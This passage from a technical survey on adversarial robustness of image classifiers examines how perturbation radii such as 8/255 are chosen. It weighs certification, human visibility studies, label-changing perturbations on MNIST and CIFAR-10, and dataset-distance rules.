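Mangal and colleagues give certification as a further reason to use norm balls. A proof needs a precise statement of what is being proved, and they argue that nobody can formally state "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but the attacker might fool both networks at once. Norms can be stated exactly, and they extend to some other changes, such as rotation, where researchers limit the angle. The radius is then in degrees, and someone still has to choose it. A proof is possible at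 any ε, so the need for certification doesn't by itself determine the size of the ball.

One result in the paper does restrict the size of the budget. It gives two conditions under which certification provides a valid lower bound on robust accuracy when perturbed images are judged by their own true labels. First, the true label must be constant throughout the ball, because a certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same there whether or not that answer is still correct. Second, images with different labels must be at least 2ε apart, because otherwise their balls would overlap and an image in the overlap would need two labels. Both conditions become harder to meet as ε grows, so they set an upper limit on the radius but no lower limit.

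For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, any two images from different classes would have to differ by at least 16/255 in at least one colour value. This condition applies to every image the task could produce, so checking the dataset can refute it but cannot fully confirm it. Whether the true label stays constant inside each ball is a separate question, which researchers have to answer by showing people the perturbed images.

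## Setting the radius by what people can see

Researchers often defend a small radius by saying that nobody would notice the change. They can check this by showing people altered pictures and finding the radius at which they start to notice. That radius depends on the pictures, the kind of change and how the experimenter questions the viewers.

### Measuring a visibility threshold

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can detect. Viewers detect changes more often as the radius grows, with no sharp cutoff, so the experimenter has to choose a detection rate, such as 50%, and use the radius at which viewers reach it.

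In a side-by-side test, the viewer sees the original and the altered picture and picks the altered one. A viewer who sees no difference will guess right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. In a single-image test, the viewer sees one picture and says whether it is altered. Some viewers will say yes to clean pictures, and more will do so if they expect many altered ones. This false-alarm rate is the baseline for a single-image test, in place of the chance level.

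Let p be the share of altered pictures that viewers identify, and g the share they would identify by guessing. A simple estimate of how often they really detect the change is

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

The percentages in this table are invented. The first two columns give the share of correct choices, and the third gives the share of "altered" answers.

| Radius | Side by side, no time limit | Side by side, a tenth of a second | One picture alone, no time limit |
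|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 1/255 | 52 | 50 | 21 |
| 2/255 | 62 | 53 | 26 |
| 4/255 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| 8/255 | 95 | 82 | 76 |

A detection rate of one half corresponds to 75% correct in the first two columns and 60% in the third. Linear interpolation between the rows gives a threshold of about 3.4/255 in the first test, 6.6/255 in the second and 6/255 in the third, although the perturbations are the same in all three. An attacker who can tolerate detection only one time in ten needs a much smaller radius, about 1.3/255 in the first test and 2.2/255 in the third. An experimenter who ignored guessing and looked for the radius at which half the answers were right would put the side-by-side threshold at zero.

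The right test depends on who will inspect the picture. The voter in the ballot attack can compare one bubble with the others on the same sheet, which is close to a side-by-side test. A moderator who reviews uploaded photographs may only glance at each one and usually hasn't seen the originals.

### Equal distances that look unequal

A threshold for one kind of change may not apply to another. In *Mean squared error: Love it or leave it?*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered one photograph in several ways, including stretching its contrast, adding noise, blurring it and compressing it heavily. They adjusted the strength of each change so that the mean squared error was nearly the same. Mean squared error is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values, so the altered pictures were all at about the same ℓ2 distance from the original. The picture with stretched contrast still looks like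 a good photograph, while the blurred and compressed ones look badly damaged.

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of mismatch using human viewers. It first surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

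Their experiment used three ImageNet photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) at 299 by 299 pixels. For each photograph they prepared ten directions of change. Eight were simple patterns, such as a rectangle in the centre or scattered dots, in which every affected value moved by the same number of steps, upwards if it was dark and downwards if it was light. They generated the other two by running the fast gradient sign method and PGD against the Inception V3 network.

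Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one notch at a time and could press another to go back. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. If they still saw no difference at 128 steps in one of the simple patterns, they could give up. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks, in which a picture suddenly turned very noisy.

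An earlier and longer account of the experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), gives more of the median thresholds. The table shows some of them, measured in ℓ∞.

| Photograph | Change | Steps out of 255 when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | Central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | 288 red values at random points | 62 |
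| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Every value in the picture | 9.5 |
| Panda | Fast gradient sign method | 4 |

The two simple changes to the panda are enough to rule out every pixel norm. By the time participants noticed the change to the whole picture, it affected more values than the square did and moved each of them further, so it was larger under any norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the black-and-white panda made the edge of the square stand out. The change to the whole picture has no such edge. It lowers the contrast slightly by lightening dark values and darkening light ones, and a change of contrast also did little harm to the look of Wang and Bovik's photograph.

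If a distance matched human perception, every picture with a just noticeable change would lie equally far from the original. For each photograph, Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest threshold distance by the smallest, so a perfect distance would have a ratio of 1. Among participants who noticed a change, the ratio was about 14 for ℓ∞, between 11 and 18 for ℓ3, which adds up the cubes of the changes, between 90 and 143 for ℓ2, and at least 46,000 for ℓ1. It was between 355 and 854 for the distance between the pictures' features in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, and above 11,000 for a distance based on structural similarity, a standard score for image quality.

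The most extreme ratios come partly from the choice of directions. Two directions changed a single colour value, which can add at most 128 to the ℓ1 distance, while the median threshold for the gradient-sign attack on the panda was over a million. These two directions alone push the ℓ1 ratio above 8,000. About half the participants never noticed the single-value changes. The ℓ∞ ratio is harder to attribute to the choice of directions, because its thresholds range widely even among the larger patterns in the table.

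For these two images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 excludes some changes that people cannot see and allows some that they can. Participants noticed the small rectangle on the cat only at 35 steps, but Inception V3 already labelled the picture a lynx at 20, so changes of 20 to 34 steps fooled the network without a typical viewer noticing. Participants noticed the gradient-sign attack on the panda at 4 steps, which is within the budget. Lowering the radius to 4/255 would remove most of the visible attack on the panda but would exclude even more of the invisible changes to the cat.

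These thresholds come from alert viewers who knew a change was coming and could look back at the original. They also depend on each person's idea of "just noticeable", because the procedure has no chance level to correct for. Three photographs and ten directions are too few to set a radius for photographs in general, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that one ℓ∞ radius marks the limit of what people see.

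### Detection rates from 1/255 to 8/255

Redgrave and Czajka (2025) used a single-image test in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, a paper mainly about a form of adversarial training that leaves the important parts of each image unperturbed. They surveyed 330 people recruited online, using bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, some of them attacked within an ℓ∞ ball.

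The instructions showed each participant a clean picture next to one perturbed at 8/255, then another clean picture next to one perturbed at 1/255 to warn them that some changes are hard to see. Participants then judged 50 pictures one at a time. Each of ten photographs appeared in five versions, one clean and the others perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

People nearly always missed the smallest perturbations, but they identified most of the perturbed pictures from 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that examples at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. They consider attacks at small radii more dangerous, especially where a human operator could spot a strange-looking picture. Their measurements on the networks support this. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of the clean bird photographs correctly but only 0.15% at 1/255,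 a radius at which people almost never noticed the perturbation.

The 80% figure needs a correction for guessing. Four out of five pictures in the survey were perturbed, and someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have identified all of them. If participants also flagged 20% of the clean pictures, a raw rate of 80% would correspond to a detection rate of 75%, or 67% if they flagged 40%. Either way, most viewers would actually be seeing the perturbation at 8/255.

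Other features of the survey's design probably raised the detection rate. The examples taught participants what adversarial noise looks like, and each photograph appeared five times, so they could compare versions from memory. A moderator who did not expect an attack would presumably notice less. Mahmood and colleagues judged 8/255 unnoticeable on a screen, but they were looking at ballot bubbles rather than photographs, so the survey need not contradict them.

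### Similarity scores in place of viewers

Experiments with people take time and money, so many papers compute a similarity score instead. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS measures the distance between the two pictures' features inside a neural network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity, and equals 0 for identical pictures. Some researchers use LPIPS to define the budget itself, but this section uses it only to check pictures made under an ℓ∞ budget.

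*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports LPIPS and SSIM for 216,000 attacked images, built to test programs that detect AI-generated pictures. As the radius grew from 8/255 to 16/255 to 32/255, average LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40, and average SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 to 0.47. Both changes indicate more distortion. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of the perturbations imperceptible, because a small measured distance does not establish that people cannot see the change.

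Individual images also differ widely from these averages. At 8/255, LPIPS had a standard deviation of 0.07, nearly as large as its mean. A viewer could easily notice the change in one image and miss it in another, even though both meet the same budget.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, compared their attack's LPIPS scores with those of everyday edits, which makes the scores easier to interpret. The attack changes how confident a model appears to be in its answer about a picture without changing the answer. At 8/255 its average LPIPS was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving a picture as a nearly lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. They found that some of the attack's changes can be seen on close inspection.

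On this scale the attack, at 0.067, is about eleven times as large as the light JPEG compression and slightly smaller than the crop, at 0.074. The attack may still be easier to notice than the crop. Cropping two pixels moves the content slightly and leaves it clean, so hardly anyone would notice without the original to compare, whereas the attack adds a pattern of noise that a viewer may notice without any original.

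No agreed LPIPS value separates visible changes from invisible ones. *T-MLA* (2025), which attacks image-compression networks, cites a "widely accepted visibility threshold of 0.01" and calls its perturbations invisible because they average 0.0028. The two-pixel crop's LPIPS is more than seven times that threshold. The human judgements behind LPIPS mostly concern which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original, and such comparisons do not show how large a change must be before people notice it.

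Researchers have also drawn different conclusions from the same LPIPS score. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes one version of an attack, with an LPIPS of about 0.24 and an SSIM of about 0.96, as reasonably imperceptible. Eddoubi and colleagues found the same LPIPS at a radius of 16/255, but with an SSIM of only 0.63, and they describe the structural changes as clearly measurable. The 2026 paper also found that JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than the attack despite leaving significant artifacts.

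Adversarial perturbations are particularly hard for a score based on a neural network to judge, because the attacker designs them to disturb a network's features. Sen and colleagues saw this with the features of Inception V3, the network they had attacked. For the macaw, the median just noticeable picture had a feature distance of 1.8 with scattered red dots and 13.6 with PGD. LPIPS uses different features and weights, so the gap may be a different size. An attacker who knows the score could also reverse the bias by searching for perturbations that keep the score low.

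Lowering learned perceptual scores can still be worthwhile when nobody has tested viewers. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* found that capping how much any single value could change reduced LPIPS and a similar learned measure while the attacks stayed effective. The paper says this result is consistent with less conspicuous changes but does not directly show that people detect them less.

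### Perturbations that sway human judgement

A perturbation may influence people even when they would dismiss it as noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, then asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding a first layer to each network that imitated how the eye blurs the edges of a scene.

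"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" used an ℓ∞ radius of 32/255, chosen so that viewers could notice the perturbation on the screen but would still name the right class given unlimited time. The control images had the same perturbation added upside down. In the cat-and-dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on controls.

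In another condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance, at a slightly larger radius of 40/255. Loss of image quality alone would not explain why they preferred one wrong answer over the other.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used radii from 2/255 to 16/255. They ran three experiments with nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The photograph showed that class in one experiment but not in the other two, where participants might, for example, choose which of two nearly identical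 pictures of something else looked more like a cat.

People chose the picture that the networks favoured more often than chance. Averaged over the radii, the excess was about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, and it grew with the radius. Participants must have picked up something from the perturbations to do this, so in that sense the perturbations were not completely invisible, even if many participants could not have said what differed. The averages do not show whether a radius of 2/255 would have been enough by itself to produce the effect.

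Forced choices can exaggerate how much people and networks agree. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* studied other kinds of adversarial image and found that agreement depended heavily on which images and answers the experimenter offered. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for these factors. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making both pictures in each pair from the same photograph, but the effect they found is still a small bias in a forced choice.

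Noticing a change, being influenced by it and seeing a different class are separate effects that begin at different radii. At 32/255, people could see the perturbation but still usually named the right class. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran a version of the brief cat-and-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls. A much smaller change can matter when the picture is already borderline. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that looked somewhat like a dog before the attack, and a perturbation of 8/255 made it look more like a dog, even when people viewed it for a long time.

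### What invisibility can justify

If viewers cannot tell an altered picture from the original, they will give both the same class. A radius below every visibility threshold therefore preserves the true label without a separate test, which suits the minimal requirement that Mangal and colleagues defend. For alert viewers of ordinary photographs, the evidence points to a radius of about 1/255 or 2/255. A radius of 4 steps is too large, because half the participants noticed the attack on the panda at or below that size, and other attacks might be easier to see.

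The budget need not be limited to invisible changes, because a visible change may leave the class clear and many attackers don't need to hide their changes. Even when an attacker must stay unnoticed, a ball small enough to exclude every visible change will also exclude many invisible ones, such as the rectangle that turned the cat into a lynx. A defender concerned about such attackers would have to test these larger invisible changes separately.

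For CIFAR-10, the visibility threshold depends strongly on how large the image appears. An image 32 pixels wide measures about 8.5 millimetres on a screen with 96 pixels per inch. When it is enlarged to the 15 centimetres that Elsayed and colleagues used, each pixel becomes a square nearly 5 millimetres across, and pixel noise looks like a coarse coloured mosaic. The threshold also depends on the image's tones. On a standard screen, adding 8 steps increases the emitted light by about 14% for a mid-grey of 128, but by about three quarters for a dark grey of 16. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attacks exploited this effect in dark regions.

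To show that 8/255 is invisible on CIFAR-10, an experimenter would have to fix the display size and viewing time, show attacked and clean images in known proportions, and report the false-alarm rate. The results would hold only for the attacks tested. The experiments by Sen and colleagues and by Redgrave and Czajka used photographs with about fifty or more times as many pixels, so they do not settle whether 8/255 is visible on CIFAR-10. But most of their viewers noticed attacks at 8/255 or below, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims it is invisible. A better argument for using 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is that it preserves the true label, because people can still recognise an airplane, for example, even when they see the noise.

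## Setting the radius by when the true label changes

A perturbation budget is too large if it lets an attacker turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. People would give the new picture a different class, but a benchmark that scores against the old class would still count a model's old answer as right, even though it is now wrong. Requiring that the true class stay the same usually allows a larger radius than requiring that the change be invisible. Croce and colleagues assumed that a radius of 8/255 preserves the true class.

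### The smallest class-changing perturbation

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give this limit an exact definition. Let O(x) be the true label of an image x. If people could not assign any class, for example because the image is a grey square, O(x) takes the special value ⊥. For an image x with true label y, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation is

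$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

ε*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. A perturbation that only makes the image unrecognisable does not count as a change of class. The distance depends on the norm and varies between images, so a single radius preserves the class of every image only if it is below the smallest ε*(x).

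An invariance adversarial example changes an image's true label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its pixels change. A model that is too insensitive to such changes still classifies it as a 3.

They argue that no choice of radius prevents both kinds of error, because pixel distances disagree with human judgement:

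1. Call a distance "aligned" if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class.
2. Pixel norms are not aligned. For some image x, the nearest image of another class, x₂, is at distance ε*(x), while an image x₁ of the same class as x is further away.
3. If the radius is below ε*(x), the ball around x leaves out x₁. A model can meet the budget and still misclassify x₁, although the change from x to x₁ is harmless.
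4. If the radius is large enough to include x₁, the ball also includes x₂. A model that meets the budget must then give x₂ the same label as x, which is wrong.

They illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the photograph by an ℓ2 norm of 19, yet random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. A budget large enough to include the noise therefore includes the pineapple too. A perturbation of this size can change every pixel in a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels by half the full range, so any photograph of a small object has the same problem.

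A model that fully meets a budget with too large a radius must misclassify x₂. If the radius is too small, the model may still classify x₁ correctly, although the budget does not require it. This is a reason to prefer a radius that is too small over one that is too large.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with such a distance could keep one example of each class and give each new image the class of its nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example always has the right class, so this method would be a perfect classifier. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not, and this distance is aligned.

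A better distance is still worth looking for despite the lemma, because a useful budget requires much less than alignment. Under an aligned distance, every photograph of a cat must be closer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. A budget only requires the true label to stay constant within a ball around each image, which is one of the two conditions that Mangal and colleagues set for certification. A pixel norm can meet this requirement if the radius is small enough, but the ball then leaves out many harmless changes.

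### Handwritten digits that change class

Tramèr and colleagues tested the usual MNIST budgets on people. For each digit, their program searched the training set for a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. It then moved each pixel of the original towards that image by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

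Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of viewers agreed on the same new class.

| Change to the digit | Digits that changed class |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |

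Perturbations within a radius of 0.3, the MNIST standard since 2017, can change the true class of at least a fifth of digits. Measured success rates are lower bounds, because a failed attempt does not prove that a digit's class can't be changed. At 0.4, a person using an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as an automated program.

At a radius of 0.4, people read the new shape that the greys form, even though rounding every pixel to black or white would still recover most of the original digit.

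A proof of robustness can be correct and still give no protection when a perturbation changes the true label. Zhang and colleagues had certified a network at a radius of 0.4, proving that for 87% of test digits it gives the correct label and keeps it under every allowed perturbation. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, this network gave the original label 96% of the time, but the right answer had changed for many of these digits, and the network agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with them on 12% of the 50 handmade examples.

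The 63% and 12% agreement rates depend much more on the budget than on this particular network. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people on roughly the digits that kept their class, which are 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. Any other model that fully met the 0.4 budget would therefore do about as badly.

Every other robust network in the comparison also did worse than the undefended one, though the samples were small. On the 21 automated digits that changed class at 0.3, the undefended network gave the new class 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 never did. At 0.4, with 37 digits, the figures were 51% and 16%. Even training at radii below 0.1 made networks more likely to miss a change of class, so a small radius does not completely prevent this error.

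Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to explain how a network can ignore changes that alter the class and still do well on ordinary test images. One feature is either +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign determines the true class, so a change of more than 1/2 can reverse the class. A second feature is either +1 or −1. It has little to do with the class in general, but it almost always matches the class in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands perturbations of up to 0.99 and scores almost perfectly on the test set. An attacker with the same budget can reverse the true class of every input without changing the classifier's answer.

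In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, but it is presumably much less useful for identifying 8s in general. The digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, and the dataset might contain no images like those in the attack, however large it grew. For the same reason, distances between images in a dataset may overstate how far apart the classes really are.

### CIFAR-10 at radii well above 8/255

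Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran an earlier study with 399 people, and its datasets included CIFAR-10. Each participant classified 25 images into ten classes. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images attacked to fool a network, and the rest saw images attacked to fool both a network and people. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the two kinds of attack by raising or lowering structural similarity to the original at the same radius. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original class.

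| Dataset and budget | Unaltered | Attacked to fool a network | Attacked to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about 25/255, more than three times the customary 8/255, and the ℓ2 radius of 6 is twelve times the one RobustBench uses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a budget of 25/255 on CIFAR-10, but it does not test 8/255. Sharif and colleagues note that a lower threshold might be safe.

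At the same ℓ∞ radius, people labeled images correctly 79% of the time under one attack and 36% under the other. Testing people on images from an ordinary attack can therefore make a budget look much safer than it is. A proper test has to search for the perturbations that mislead people most.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the MNIST digits altered to fool people, average confidence was 4.19, so most participants clearly saw a different digit. On the CIFAR-10 images attacked in ℓ∞, it fell from 4.45 to 3.04, so many of those images had probably become hard to recognise rather than turned into something else. Such changes do not count towards ε*(x).

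### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the 8/255 budget itself. They trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the best result at the time. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the network got wrong, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then classified the originals. GPT-4 was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

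The researchers accepted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 adversarial images were invalid. People no longer saw the original class in them, but the benchmark still scored the network against that class. In 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, a horse came to look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

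Removing the 727 invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy of people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both figures had to rise, because the network had misclassified all 727 images and people had misclassified most of them. The increase in human accuracy is therefore not independent evidence that the researchers removed the right images.

The estimate of 90.46% also assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. The raters never saw those images. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, participants misclassified 7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images that a network had classified correctly. If the three raters made errors at that rate on the 7,371, their overall accuracy would be about 85%. They knew the dataset well, so they might have done better than people recruited online.

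Some of the raters' errors had nothing to do with the attack. The raters named the original class on about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images, which Bartoldson and colleagues report was 25% lower than on the originals. If that means percentage points, the raters also misclassified about 11% of the originals, or nearly 300 images, and about 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would remain without any attack. The 2,629 images were harder than average because they included about 630 that the network misclassified even before the attack, when its accuracy on clean images was 93.68%.

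The number of invalid images also depends on the panel. GPT-4 named the original class on only 44% of the attacked images, but its mistakes cannot have raised the number, because under the rule an extra vote can only make an image valid. More human raters would probably have lowered it, since one confident correct answer is enough to make an image valid. However, the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might change the class of many more images, including some of the 7,371.

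Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy grew with the size of the network and its training set. They extrapolated that it would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training. They take the match with their human estimate as a sign that invalid images set the limit, but this is weak evidence given the assumptions behind the human figure. The certified MNIST network also shows that a model can score higher than people would on such a benchmark by keeping the original label after the class has changed. A score above 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may be possible but would not necessarily be an improvement.

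*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives further, informal evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change the class people see. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience mostly took an attacked picture of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the model did. A few chosen pictures can't show how common such changes are.

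The 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 is therefore a little too large to preserve every true label. It is still a reasonable approximation for most images, since the raters found 7.3% of the test set invalid and only about 3% clearly deceptive. Invalid images hardly mattered in 2017, when the best network scored 46%, but they may account for over a quarter of the remaining failures in networks that score above 70%. Bartoldson and colleagues tested only one radius, so their results do not show how much smaller it would have to be to avoid invalid images.

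### Larger photographs and attacks on robust networks

Whether a perturbation changes what people see depends strongly on the network an attacker uses to design it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal classes, such as dog, bird or crab.

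Perturbations designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people. But when the researchers used a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 to design perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers chose the new class in advance, people picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

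An ℓ2 length of 30 is small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues estimate at about 130. They also estimate that people withstand random noise of length 30. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same budget had no effect on people either. A researcher who tested this radius only with noise, blended photographs or attacks on an ordinary network would wrongly conclude that it preserves the true label, so a test of any budget should include attacks on robust networks.

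A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes every value by about 20/255. This is far larger than RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, so the result is not evidence against that budget, but it casts doubt on the radius of 16/255 that Dong and colleagues used. Gaziv and colleagues also tried ℓ∞ limits and judged by eye that the images changed in a similar way.

The effect hardly varied between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time probably does not explain it. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that people misread attacked images even with unlimited time. However, a forced choice among nine animals does not let people answer that an image is unrecognisable. Some of the 90% may be guesses about ruined images, so the 60% is better evidence that people saw a new class.

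Later studies have extended this work but have not repeated the experiment. *L-WISE* (2024) instead uses small perturbations to make an image a clearer example of its own class. This supports the claim that small, well-chosen changes affect how people classify images, but it does not measure how easily such changes can make people choose a different class.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how closely robust networks match people. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of four ImageNet networks, all trained at 4/255, confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. On the pictures designed to expose its disagreements, each network agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants, by comparison,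 matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

The researchers chose these pictures to be difficult, but 17 other robust networks that played no part in the selection also agreed with individual participants less often than participants agreed with each other (67% of the time on average, compared with 81%). More robust networks did not agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures were not small perturbations of photographs, so the study does not contradict Gaziv and colleagues. Researchers can therefore use a robust network to find perturbations that may change the class, but people still have to judge whether they do.

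### Removing images, relabelling them and augmenting the data

Lowering the radius is the most direct remedy, but it also excludes some perturbations that don't change the true label. Some researchers therefore keep the radius and change the images or labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This removes failures that shouldn't count against the network, but it may also remove real ones, because an attack that uses the full budget may destroy the original class when a smaller perturbation would have fooled the network and left the class clear. Assuming all of the network's other failures were valid, its score against class-preserving attacks would be between 73.71% (if a valid attack exists for every removed image) and 80.98% (if none does). The reported 79.49% is near the top of this range.

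The list of invalid images also applies to only one network. Attacking another network produces different perturbations, so raters would have to judge the new images. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each image, but note that this would require either an automatic way to set it or human feedback on every image.

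Checking a sample of attacked images takes much less work. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for an attack that lays geometric masks over photographs. Six people classified 25 images at each difficulty level and were right more than 93% of the time at every level. A sample of that size can show that an attack often makes the class unrecognizable, but it could easily miss a problem affecting 3% of images.

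Another option is to relabel the altered images and train on them. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They generated 500 altered digits with the 2020 program, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. They tested networks on clean digits, on 100 digits attacked at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and on the 100 handmade invariance examples from 2020.

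| Training | Clean digits | Attacked at 0.3 | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and altered digits together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both adversarial and invariance examples gave the best compromise. Compared with adversarial training alone, accuracy was about 10 points lower against ordinary attacks and about 13 points higher on the invariance examples. The labels had to come from people, because when Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels from the program, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% with human labels.

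New labels cannot remove the conflict as long as the benchmark scores every image in the ball against the original label. If a perturbation within the 0.3 radius turns one digit into another, a network that correctly recognises the new digit fails the robustness test. A consistent test would need the true label of every attacked image, including those that the attack generates while it runs.

Data augmentation adds altered training images whose class is already known. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits slightly before applying the ℓ∞ attack during training, to stop networks from relying on features that predict the class only because the dataset is tidy. As the radius grew, networks became less able to withstand both kinds of change, which is expected if larger budgets require wrong answers. The augmented networks agreed with people more often on the invariance examples,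 but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

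## Setting the radius by the distance between classes

A labelled dataset already records which class people gave each image, so researchers have tried to work out a safe radius from the dataset alone. They measure the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class and set the radius to a fraction of that distance. This method needs no new human raters and works for any norm.

### A tenth of the average distance

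Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used an early rule of this kind in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They took tasks with two classes and m training images, where image x_i has label y_i, and computed

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\min_{j:\,y_j \neq y_i} \|x_i - x_j\|_2$$

κ is the average distance from an image to the closest image of the opposite class. A perturbation is assumed to preserve the true label if its ℓ2 norm is at most κ/10.

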